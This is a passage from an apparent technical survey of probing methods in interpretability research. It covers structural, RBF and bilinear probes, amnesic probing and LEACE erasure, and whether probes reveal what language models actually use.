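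*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) explains that the original probe fits squared distances, which can match any tree. For example, a verb can be at the origin and its three dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each dependent then has a squared distance of 1 from the verb and 2 from the other dependents, as in the tree. Unsquared distances can't match this tree, because two dependents that are 1 away from the verb and 2 away from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and a third cannot lie opposite both.

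Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for both ELMo and BERT, but not for their baselines. Since ELMo has no attention heads, a network can arrange words in this way without them.

### Changing the function without adding weights

White and colleagues thought it unfair to compare a linear probe with a neural network that has many more weights. Instead, they changed how the structural probe measures distance. A kernel κ is a function that scores the similarity of two vectors, and it defines a distance by

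d(a, b)² = κ(a, a) − 2κ(a, b) + κ(b, b)

Here a and b are the projected vectors Bhᵢ and Bhⱼ. The researchers compared four kernels, all with the same matrix B to learn:

- linear, a·b, which gives back the original distance D
- polynomial, (a·b + c)ᵖ, which multiplies coordinates together
- sigmoid, tanh(αa·b + β)
- radial basis function (RBF), exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

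Each probe was trained on multilingual BERT's activations for up to 12,000 sentences per language, split into training, development and test sets. The first four columns of results give the percentage of correct links. The last two give the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which measures how well the probe ranks all word pairs by distance, including those with no direct link.

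| Language | Linear | Polynomial | Sigmoid | RBF | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 43.14 | 60.99 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 41.62 | 62.77 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 53.14 | 63.08 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 44.48 | 71.87 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 44.30 | 56.96 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
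| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 51.77 | 61.67 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe found more correct links than the linear probe in all six languages, by 2.6 to 8.4 percentage points, and every difference was statistically significant. The polynomial kernel helped only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in every language. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes some syntax non-linearly and that the RBF kernel's particular form produced the gain. But they penalised large or high-rank matrices during training and credited the gain to the kernel and these penalties together, so the kernel alone may account for only part of it.

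The rank correlations are less favourable to the RBF kernel. It beat the linear probe in three languages and did worse in the other three. It had the highest correlation of all four kernels only in Basque and Turkish, since the polynomial kernel did better in Tamil.

### The resemblance to an attention weight

White and colleagues suggest that the RBF kernel does well because it resembles BERT's attention. Their derivation assumes that the projected vectors have length one. Expanding the squared distance then gives

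‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2 − 2a·b

If m is the number of dimensions in the head and σ² = √m, the kernel becomes

exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2√m) = exp(−1/√m) × exp(a·b / √m)

The factor exp(−1/√m) is the same for every pair. The other factor is what an attention head computes for a pair of tokens before the softmax divides by the total, if the head's query and key matrices both equal B.

Real attention heads have different query and key matrices, so they can score the two directions of a link differently. The RBF kernel and the attentional probe with equal queries and keys both give the two directions the same score. The RBF kernel also always gives its highest score to a word paired with itself. The structural probe's task ignores the direction of links, so it doesn't test for this difference in direction. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that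 the probe's distances were meant to capture only the presence of a link, not its direction or type.

The vectors also don't have to have length one. Let the query be (1, 0) and compare the keys (1, 0) and (2, 0). Their dot products with the query are 1 and 2, so an attention head gives more weight to the longer key. Their squared distances from the query are 0 and 1, so the RBF kernel gives a higher value to the shorter one.

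The researchers also acknowledge that their activations came from BERT's final layer, which no attention head reads. They argue that the final activations should still resemble those the heads received, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some resemblance, but probing the inputs of the attention layers would have been a more direct test.

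The biggest problem is that the derivation applies equally well to the linear probe. If all the vectors have length one, then D² = 2 − 2a·b, so the pairs with the smallest linear distances are also the pairs with the highest attention weights. Since both probes resemble attention, that resemblance can't explain why one of them did better.

### Both probes can predict the same trees

The RBF probe's distance is a function of the linear one:

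d = √(2 − 2 exp(−D² / 2σ²))

This holds for vectors of any length. Because d increases whenever D does, both probes rank the pairs of words in the same order for any given matrix B. A minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so the linear probe would predict the same trees as the RBF probe if it used the same weights. The rank correlations would also be the same.

The RBF kernel therefore changes which matrix B the training finds, but it doesn't let the probe express any trees that the linear probe can't. Its advantage is not evidence that BERT encodes those trees non-linearly. The polynomial and sigmoid kernels do change which trees a probe can express, but they did not help consistently.

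White and colleagues describe how this could happen when discussing the weak rank correlations. The RBF distance d flattens out as the distance D between words grows. With σ = 1, increasing D from 1 to 2 raises d from 0.89 to 1.32, but increasing D from 3 to 4 raises it by less than 0.01. Pairs that are far apart therefore have almost no influence on training, which mainly fits the distances between nearby words. In a sentence of 20 words, only 19 of the 190 pairs are directly linked, so 90% of the terms in the linear probe's loss concern pairs that don't count towards the percentage of correct links.

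*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes a "perceptron probe" that could test this explanation. It uses the same function as the structural probe but is trained to predict the correct tree instead of the correct distances. If it performed as well as the RBF probe on the same data, neither added capacity nor a resemblance to attention would be needed to explain the result. White and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

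### A re-examination in 2024

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, tried to repeat the experiment and could not. They found it unclear how White and colleagues had calculated the distance between two words, although the earlier paper does give a formula. They built a different version, which transforms each word separately and then compares the results:

φ(a) = exp(−‖a‖² / 2σ²), d(a, b) = ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖

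On an English treebank, the RBF probe found 69.71% of links from BERT's last layer, compared with 66.65% for the linear probe. With the larger version of BERT, the RBF probe scored 60.77% and the linear probe 60.10%.

This redesign no longer resembles attention, because φ never compares two words. If that resemblance had caused the original gain, there would be no reason to expect a gain here. However, the experiment doesn't show what did cause the original gain. Taken literally, the formula turns each word into a single number that depends only on the length of its vector. The predicted tree would then be a chain linking the words in order of that number, and no word could have more than two links. A score near 70% is hard to reconcile with that limit, so the code may have applied the function to each coordinate separately.

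### Attention weights that depend only on position

Copying attention can also reduce a probe's capacity. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained networks the size of GPT-2 small on artificial languages. Each language had a grammar that starts with one symbol and replaces every symbol with two or three others, producing a string of hundreds of tokens after six rounds. These replacements form a tree, which the network had never seen. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to know whether the network's last layer encoded the symbols above each token in that tree.

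Some of these symbols depend on tokens that come later, so the probe has to read the whole string. For 300 tokens with 768 numbers each, a linear probe needs 230,400 weights to score one symbol at one position, and about 69 million if each position has its own weights. Allen-Zhu and Li used 16 "heads" instead:

G(i) = Σᵣ Σₖ wᵣ(i, k) fᵣ(hₖ)

Each fᵣ is a linear function that all positions share. The weight wᵣ(i, k) comes from a softmax over dot products, as in attention, but the dot products are between learned vectors for positions i and k rather than between activations. These weights are the same for every string, so the probe is still linear in the activations and cannot compute anything that an unrestricted linear probe could not.

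Allen-Zhu and Li report that this design "significantly reduces sample complexity" and makes the right linear function much easier to find. They give no figures for an unrestricted linear probe or another compact design, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also applied the same probe to an untrained network. The table gives accuracy in percent for the hardest of their main grammars, with level 6 closest to the tokens. Each level has three possible symbols.

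| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, standard GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| Trained, rotary position embedding | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

Training the standard network raised the probe's accuracy by 17 to 50 percentage points, depending on the level, so the probe's capacity can't explain all of its accuracy on the trained networks. The probe's form may also suit these networks, since their attention weights depended mainly on the distance between tokens, and a variant whose attention used only relative position still learned the grammars well. But the heads also favoured tokens at the ends of phrases, which a probe with fixed position weights doesn't capture. The attention-like weighting was barely necessary at the ends of phrases, where a linear probe on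 the token itself or its immediate neighbours could already recover the symbols.

### Which attribute belongs to which entity

A probe has to compare two tokens to recover binding, just as it does to recover syntax trees. For example, a linear probe can detect the names and countries in "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", but it takes a comparison to find out who lives where.

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) combines linear and bilinear reading. Linear probes first identify the names and attributes in the text, and a bilinear score, hᵢᵀHhⱼ, then matches each attribute with a name. The score is based on the idea that an activation is the sum of a word vector and a binding vector. If the text links "Alice" with "Laos", their binding vectors match under H.

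One could fit H to labelled pairs, but Feng and colleagues argued that such a matrix would capture only the variation in its training texts. They estimated it from the model's behaviour instead:

1. Shift the activations of the two names to the midpoint between their binding vectors, and do the same for the two countries. The model can then only guess who lives where.
2. Add a small vector x to the activation for "Alice" and subtract it from that for "Bob". Add y to "Laos" and subtract it from "Peru".
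3. Ask the model where each person lives, and record the average probability of the correct answers, F(x, y). With no added vectors, this is 0.5.
4. Calculate how the effect of x on F changes with y. If F(x, y) is close to 0.5 + xᵀMy, this second derivative is M, which serves as H.

The researchers tested the probes on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2. They built the probes from simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, where their overlap with the true propositions was within 10% of what the model achieved when asked directly. H is not fitted to labelled pairs, so memorising such pairs cannot explain this success. The result is good evidence for a product of two activations, but not for a particular attention head, because F depends on everything the model computes after the edited layers. The earlier paper *How do Language Models Bind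 Entities in Context?* (2023) speculated that attention heads compare binding vectors.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that some binding information can be read without a bilinear probe. They numbered the entities and relations in a text in order of appearance. In "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", the attribute "Perm" belongs to entity 1 and relation 2. A linear regression recovered both numbers almost perfectly from the attribute's activation in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, using only two to five directions. The two numbers form a grid, and moving an activation across it changed which attribute the model favoured. Moving activations along random directions had little or no effect on the model's accuracy.

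A linear probe works here because earlier layers have already written the entity's number into the attribute's vector. Deciding whether two tokens have the same number still requires comparing them, as in the number-agreement example. Whether a bilinear probe is the right choice therefore depends on which step the researcher is studying.

There also isn't always a single property to compare. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models on ten binding tasks and found that they combine three ways of retrieving an entity. The position-based one works well for entities near the beginning or end of the context but becomes unreliable in the middle. A bilinear probe that had learned to match only positions would fail for entities in the middle, even if its form were right.

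Vision models allow a more direct comparison. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) trained a bilinear probe to decide whether two image patches belong to the same object. This probe did better than one that used the next layer's own query and key matrices and learned only a threshold. Both compute a product of two activations, so the gain came from fitting the weights to the labels rather than from the general form.

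The comparison probably put the network's weights at a disadvantage, though. The formula multiplies a whole layer's query and key matrices, which sums the scores of all its heads and could hide a head that tracks objects. As printed, the formula also makes higher-scoring pairs less likely to count as the same object, which would weaken the baseline if the code did the same. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) avoids this summing by measuring the queries, keys and scores of individual heads.

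### The right form with the wrong inputs

An experiment from November 2026 shows that copying the form of attention is not enough. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, studied whether a language model represents the option it is about to reject. Gemma-4-31B-it read a description of a maze-like graph in which action A or B led through a series of states with arbitrary names to a reward. Just before the model answered, the probe had to pick out the state two steps along the branch that the model did not choose. It scored each candidate c by

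s(c) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c)

where z is the activation at the prompt's last token and e(c) is a vector for the candidate's name. The score has the same form as an attention head's, and a softmax compares the candidates.

Sion first used static keys, where each e(c) was the average of the context-free input embeddings of the tokens in the name. The test used pairs of related graphs, and the probe had to be right on both. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while random guessing among six candidates would succeed on 2.8%. A baseline that used only a few features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%.

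Sion found that the probe also performed near chance on states that the prompt explicitly linked to an action, so the earlier result did not establish that the model failed to represent the rejected branch. Sion then replaced the static keys with contextual ones, taken from the model's activations at the point where the prompt mentions each state as a destination. Accuracy on the first state of the chosen branch rose to about 96%. For the state on the rejected branch, it reached 82% on single graphs and 69% on pairs.

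The original probe failed because of what it compared, not because it lacked capacity. Similar probes with static keys had scored 80 to 93% on their training graphs but only 24 to 31% on new ones, so they had more than enough capacity to memorise. An attention head computes its queries and keys from activations at the same layer, but the original probe compared a deep activation with raw word embeddings, which no component of the model does. The probe also could not learn the names in advance, because every graph had new ones.

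An older experiment used inputs closer to those of a real reader. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed language models for facts about the objects in a text-based game. They wrote each possible fact as a sentence, such as "the key is in the chest", and encoded it with the same model that had processed the game's text. Their bilinear probe then compared this vector with the objects' activations. With T5, the probe labelled all the facts correctly for 53.8% of game states, compared with 11.3% for an untrained network.

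Contextual keys create a new problem because they may already contain the answer. In Sion's experiment, a control given the contextual keys and the model's chosen letter, but not the activation z, identified the first state of the chosen branch with up to 100% accuracy. Because only two states lay at that depth, a control could also find the rejected state by identifying the chosen one and picking the other. This method was right on 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for the bilinear probe.

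Sion therefore designed pairs of graphs in which the correct answer changed but the relevant keys were bit-for-bit identical. Any probe that used only the keys and the model's choice would give the same answer for both graphs, so its accuracy could not exceed 50%. The bilinear probe reached 52.1%, no better than chance, although it identified the first state of the chosen branch among twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy. When the order of the rules allowed the keys to differ, it reached 70.3%, while the best of three controls without the full query-key comparison reached 51.7%. The comparison thus added something the keys alone did not, but Sion made this analysis after seeing the results and did not separately test the controls' capacity on these pairs.

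### Equal numbers of weights do not mean equal capacity

One of Sion's controls was a bilinear probe with the same number of weights as the main probe. It scored 40.3% on pairs, while a linear control scored 57.1%. Comparing the main probe with only the bilinear control would have made the main probe look better than it was.

The number of weights can also be a misleading measure of complexity in theory. The rules x > w and sin(wx) > 0 each have one adjustable number, but the first can divide a line at only one point, while the second can reproduce any pattern of labels on suitably placed points. White and colleagues acknowledge that their claim to have added no complexity depends on the number of weights being a good measure of complexity.

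A probe with fewer weights can also be enough if it has the right structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) again uses the Othello board, where a linear probe needs a separate direction for each of three states on each of 64 squares. The new probe builds these directions by combining a vector for the square with a vector for the state. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Its structure matches the board rather than any part of the network that reads the information, so a gain from a better-chosen structure need not come from matching how the network reads.

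The amount of training data also matters. In Sion's experiment, accuracy on the first state of the chosen branch was 39% with about 218 training graphs, 62% with 421 and 75% with 852. A difference of a few points between two probe designs could therefore just mean that one learns more slowly.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the probe the same and changing its input. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested whether CLIP, a model that links images and text, encodes spatial relations. On the early layers, an MLP probe scored higher than a linear probe, reaching up to 0.214. But the same MLP scored 0.218 on a plain list of the words in each text, so the early layers may have added nothing beyond the words.

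*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) used the same kind of bilinear probe on different language models to recover relations between entities. The probes' precision rose sharply in the middle layers of a model without the reversal curse, which is the failure to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B". The probe's capacity can't explain the difference between the models, since it was the same kind of probe in each. This is evidence about how the models store relations, but the study doesn't compare the bilinear form with an equally powerful alternative.

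### A comparison that would separate them

To separate match from capacity, a researcher would have to change both the probe and the reader. One could train two small transformers on the same data that differ only in how their attention heads score pairs of tokens. Network A would use the usual query-key product. Network B would use an additive score, which passes a sum through a non-linear function g:

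score(i, j) = vᵀ g(W₁hᵢ + W₂hⱼ)

The researcher would then train a probe of each form on both networks. The probes' sizes are easy to match: with vectors of 768 numbers and 64 rows in each matrix, the product probe has 98,304 weights and the additive probe has 98,368. Both probes should receive the normalised activations that the heads receive, with the same labels, training examples and loss. To check capacity further, the researcher could shuffle the labels among pairs of words at the same distance and adjust the probes' sizes until both fit the shuffled labels equally well.

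The quantity of interest is the difference between two differences:

(product probe − additive probe, on network A) − (product probe − additive probe, on network B)

The comparison takes the product probe's lead over the additive probe on network A and subtracts its lead on network B. If the product probe scores 90% and the additive probe 80% on both networks, the difference is zero, and the product probe is better at the task on either network. If the scores are 90% and 80% on network A but 80% and 90% on network B, the difference is 20 points, and each probe does better where it matches the reader. If a probe has the same advantage on both networks, that advantage cancels out, whether it comes from capacity, easier training or a better fit to the labels.

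Saurez and colleagues ran part of this design in their division experiment, where a linear probe failed on a network whose last layer was an MLP. No published study appears to have run the full comparison for attention heads.

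## Whether a well-matched probe shows what the network uses

If that comparison favoured matching, it would show that a network's activations suit the kind of component that reads them, but not that any component reads the property in question. To show that the network uses the property, and not just that an attention head could read it, a researcher must also show that some head's weights extract the property and that what the head writes to the residual stream changes what the network does next.

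No single head in BERT met the first condition for whole syntax trees. The second condition fails if a head copies a noun's number into the verb's vector along a direction that no later component reads. A probe on that vector will score 100%, but the network's answers will be the same as if the head had copied nothing.

### Removing a property and watching the output

Researchers usually test whether a network uses a property by deleting it from the activations and checking whether the network performs worse. Elazar and colleagues developed one such test in *Amnesic Probing*, using a linear probe to remove the property.

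1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activation h. For a property with two values, the probe has one weight vector w.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along w: h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w. The probe's weighted sum w·h′ is now zero for every example.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
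4. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations and measure its predictions.

The third step matters because one round often leaves some of the information in place. Suppose plural nouns average (1, 1) and singular nouns (−1, −1), but the second coordinate is much noisier than the first. The first probe will rely almost entirely on the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves the second, which still predicts grammatical number better than chance.

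Deleting many directions can harm a network whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions, and the other gives the correct label back to the network through a retrained output layer. If accuracy recovers with the label, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. The label control is lenient, because the label may give the network information it never had. After they removed 12 part-of-speech tags, for example, this control raised accuracy to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%.

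The main experiment edited BERT's final activations. The input words were visible, so BERT only had to reproduce them. It got about 94% right before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
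| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe detected where phrases start with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for deleting random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that removal caused, although six properties are too few to generalize much from.

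The evidence on grammatical relations is weaker than the large drop suggests. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, and removing random directions did almost as much harm. When the researchers hid the words from BERT, as in its training, BERT predicted 4.7% of them correctly after either removal. By the study's own standard, that result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations to predict hidden words.

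The test was more informative about parts of speech. With the words hidden, removing the 12 tags lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. The larger drop for determiners makes sense, because knowing that a hidden word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, compared with thousands for a noun. With the tags removed, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "a" with "final" in another.

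### Grammatical number in BERT

A removal test is easier to interpret if the network can't do the task without the property. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, therefore chose subject–verb agreement, which depends on grammatical number. They gave BERT sentences with the verb hidden, such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", where it had to prefer "goes" to "go". They call an encoding functional if the model uses it, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it.

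They removed grammatical number from either the subject noun or the hidden verb's position, one layer at a time. The table gives the resulting drop in agreement-task accuracy, in percentage points.

| Layer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from the noun | 32 | 29 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removed from the hidden verb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

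Removing as many random directions at these layers lowered performance by at most one point. The noun's number therefore matters in the early layers, and BERT has passed it on by layer 9. But a linear probe can read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, including layer 10, where the model no longer depends on it. Changing the form of the probe would not reveal this, because number is as readable after the model has finished using it as before.

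A probe's training data can mislead as well as its form. BERT encodes grammatical number in separate directions for nouns and verbs, but a linear probe trained on both together read number correctly from both, and also from hidden verbs, which wrongly suggested a single shared code. Removing the directions this probe had learned harmed the model at the noun but had little effect at the hidden verb. Removing directions learned from nouns alone had no effect at the verb, and removing those learned from verbs alone had no effect at the noun.

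Lasri and colleagues also traced how information gets from the noun to the verb by blocking attention. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. Blocking the verb's attention to the noun over a range of layers lowered performance by about 10 points, while stopping every token from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40. Most of the information therefore reached the verb through other words. An attentional probe on noun–verb pairs could link the two words correctly even though the network moves most of the information between them indirectly.

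### What linear erasure leaves behind

These removal tests delete only what a linear probe can read. Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label.

One direction of the proof shows that if all the labels have the same average activation μ, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the probe's outputs, so its average over the examples with a given label is at least as high as its value at their average output. Because the probe is linear, that average output is its output for μ. Giving every example the output for μ therefore never raises the cross-entropy.

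The theorem leads to a formula that erases the differences in one step and changes the activations as little as possible:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the directions in which the rescaled activations vary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, this method removes at most one direction for a property with two values. With the repeated-probe method, by contrast, Lasri and colleagues had to remove between 17 and 70 directions from the nouns' activations, depending on the layer.

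A non-linear reader can still distinguish two classes whose averages are equal. In the number-agreement example, the pairs (x, y) that agree, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average (0, 0), and so do the pairs that disagree, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The formula therefore changes nothing, and an attention head can still compute xy. A researcher who "erased" agreement this way and saw no damage might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

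Even a single weighted sum can be informative if a threshold follows it. Suppose the sum is always 0 for singular words. For plural words, it is 1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth, so both averages are 0. A threshold at 0.5 then classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly, and one hidden unit in an MLP layer can apply that threshold. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy would find nothing, because the rare value of −9 would make the loss too high for any confident rule. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that AUROC can stay above chance when the averages are equal.

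Belrose and colleagues state that if no probe in a family can extract a property, the network can't use it either, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the network. This is the architectural bottleneck principle applied to erasure. Linear erasure is a fair test when an unembedding reads the representation next, but not when an MLP layer or a query-key product does. Belrose and colleagues defend linear erasure on the grounds that networks seem to encode many features linearly. They also erase the property at every layer so that later layers have less chance to restore it.

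When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers still recovered most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers may have read the information non-linearly, or obtained it from the special tokens that the researchers had left unedited.

Choosing a different property to erase can help. Erasing agreement from (x, y) does nothing, but erasing the noun's number sets x to zero, which makes the product xy zero too. A researcher who suspects that a head compares two features should therefore erase one of the features rather than the result of the comparison.

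### When removal and steering disagree

A researcher can also push activations along a direction, rather than delete it, and see whether the answer changes. The two tests don't always give the same result. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked language models about causes in prompts whose evidence contradicted common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models and 80 questions, linear probes recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least 97% of the time, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53% of the time.

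Ding and Zhang found the main direction along which Qwen2.5-7B's activations differed between paired prompts with cause and effect swapped. Deleting it removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. This is weaker evidence of use than the 96% suggests, because deleting a direction chosen for separating the paired activations will itself make them more alike. LEACE, which targets the label instead of the difference between the pairs, removed only 22% of the difference in predictions.

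Pushing activations along the same direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The direction therefore contributes to the model's predictions but cannot reverse the answer by itself, at least at the strengths tested. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 57% of the model's 42 wrong answers. Something in that layer can change the answer, but the single direction accounts for little of that effect.

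### A truth probe, feature by feature

A probe's direction may matter to the network even if most of its component features do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B. When they told the model to give wrong answers about factual statements, the probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

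They used a sparse autoencoder to write each activation as a sum Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly it is active. If the probe has weights w, its score is then roughly Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ). They ranked the 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in fᵢ.

Of the 16 features most aligned with the probe, only 2 were among the 16 to which the output was most sensitive. Two random lists of 16 would share 0.02 features on average, so the overlap is far above chance but still small.

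The researchers then deleted sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Deleting 16 of the features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so the edits had not broken it.

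The comparison favours the shared features because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their estimated effect on the output. But a second experiment with 16 features per set shows that this selection can't be the whole explanation.

| What the researchers deleted | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
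| Features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The features with the highest sensitivity flipped only 5.4% of answers on their own. Sensitivity measures the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of deleting a feature.

The second row is more favourable to probes than the paper's title suggests. The researchers chose the features in that row by how much they contributed to the probe's score on real examples, without using the model's output, and deleting them flipped almost as many answers as deleting the whole direction. Alignment alone is a poor guide because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical activation of 0.01 adds 0.009 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation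 of 5 adds 1. In this case the model does use the direction that the probe found, but the probe's weights alone don't show which features matter.

It is less clear that the model uses the direction as a representation of truth. In a test on 800 statements, deleting 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. The edit pushed the model towards saying "False" instead of making it honest, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one layer of one model with one autoencoder, so the percentages may not hold for other layers, models or autoencoders.

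### Syntactic probes and grammatical judgements

If probes measured what networks use, models with better probe scores should behave better. Agarwal and colleagues tested this for syntax in 32 language models. They measured how well three probes recovered the syntactic links between words in each sentence, and how often each model gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical version of it. One pair was "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates".

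None of the three probes predicted the models' overall accuracy. The relationship was significant for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the use of words such as "himself" that refer back to another word. A control probe that predicted similarities between word meanings produced a similar fit for that phenomenon, so the relationship may have nothing to do with syntax.

An average over whole sentences could hide a connection, so for four difficult types of sentence the researchers also looked at the one link that mattered in each pair, such as that between "guests" and "donate". In 40 to 60% of cases, either the probe found the link and the model preferred the correct sentence, or the probe missed the link and the model didn't prefer the correct sentence. That is about how often the two results would match if they were unrelated. For example, if the probe and the model were each right 70%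 of the time, independently of each other, they would match 58% of the time.

This evidence weighs against using such probes to judge a model's grammar, but it weighs less against matched probes, because all three probes compare words by distance instead of copying an attention head. The overall accuracies were also close together, at roughly 78% to 86%, which leaves little variation for any probe to predict. And a model can choose "donate" without representing the whole tree, as long as information about the subject's number reaches the verb.

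### Probes that read the format of the task

A probe can also succeed by reading a different property that correlates with the label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained linear probes to tell which of three kinds of reasoning a question required. Each kind was represented by 250 questions from its own dataset: logic puzzles for deduction, science questions for induction, and choices between two explanations for abduction. At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, the probe was 100% accurate.

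But a probe that recognised the datasets would also be 100% accurate, since each kind of reasoning had its own dataset. Sahoo and colleagues tried to check for this by predicting the activations from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracting the prediction. A probe on what was left scored 33.5%, about the same as guessing. They concluded that the original probe had detected only format.

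That conclusion goes too far, because the result was practically certain in advance. The dataset and the label are the same variable here, so subtracting what the dataset predicts makes the average activation nearly equal for all three labels. The theorem in *LEACE* implies that no linear probe can then do better than guessing, even if the original probe had read real differences in reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have removed a real signal. The experiment shows only that this design can't separate reasoning from format, not which of them the probe read.

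Their steering test is also inconclusive. It used at most 15 questions, and the chosen direction corrected 40% of the wrong answers, compared with an average of 32% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions corrected at least as many as the chosen one. A better test would use questions of all three kinds with the same format and vocabulary. Matching the probe to an attention head or an MLP layer would not help, since those components could also read the format.

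An encoding probe is another way to deal with correlated properties. It predicts activations from properties, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, left out one property at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. If word identity already accounts for everything that part of speech explains, leaving out part of speech doesn't make the prediction worse, however easily an ordinary probe can read it.

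An encoding probe also puts properties on a common scale, so it can compare how strongly each one shapes the activations. Accuracy scores from ordinary probes can't be used this way. In a speech model, such probes identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but speaker identity doesn't necessarily shape the activations more. Shen and colleagues note that the encoding probe is still observational, so a property could account for much of the variation in a layer and have no effect on the output.

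### Interventions can be too flexible as well

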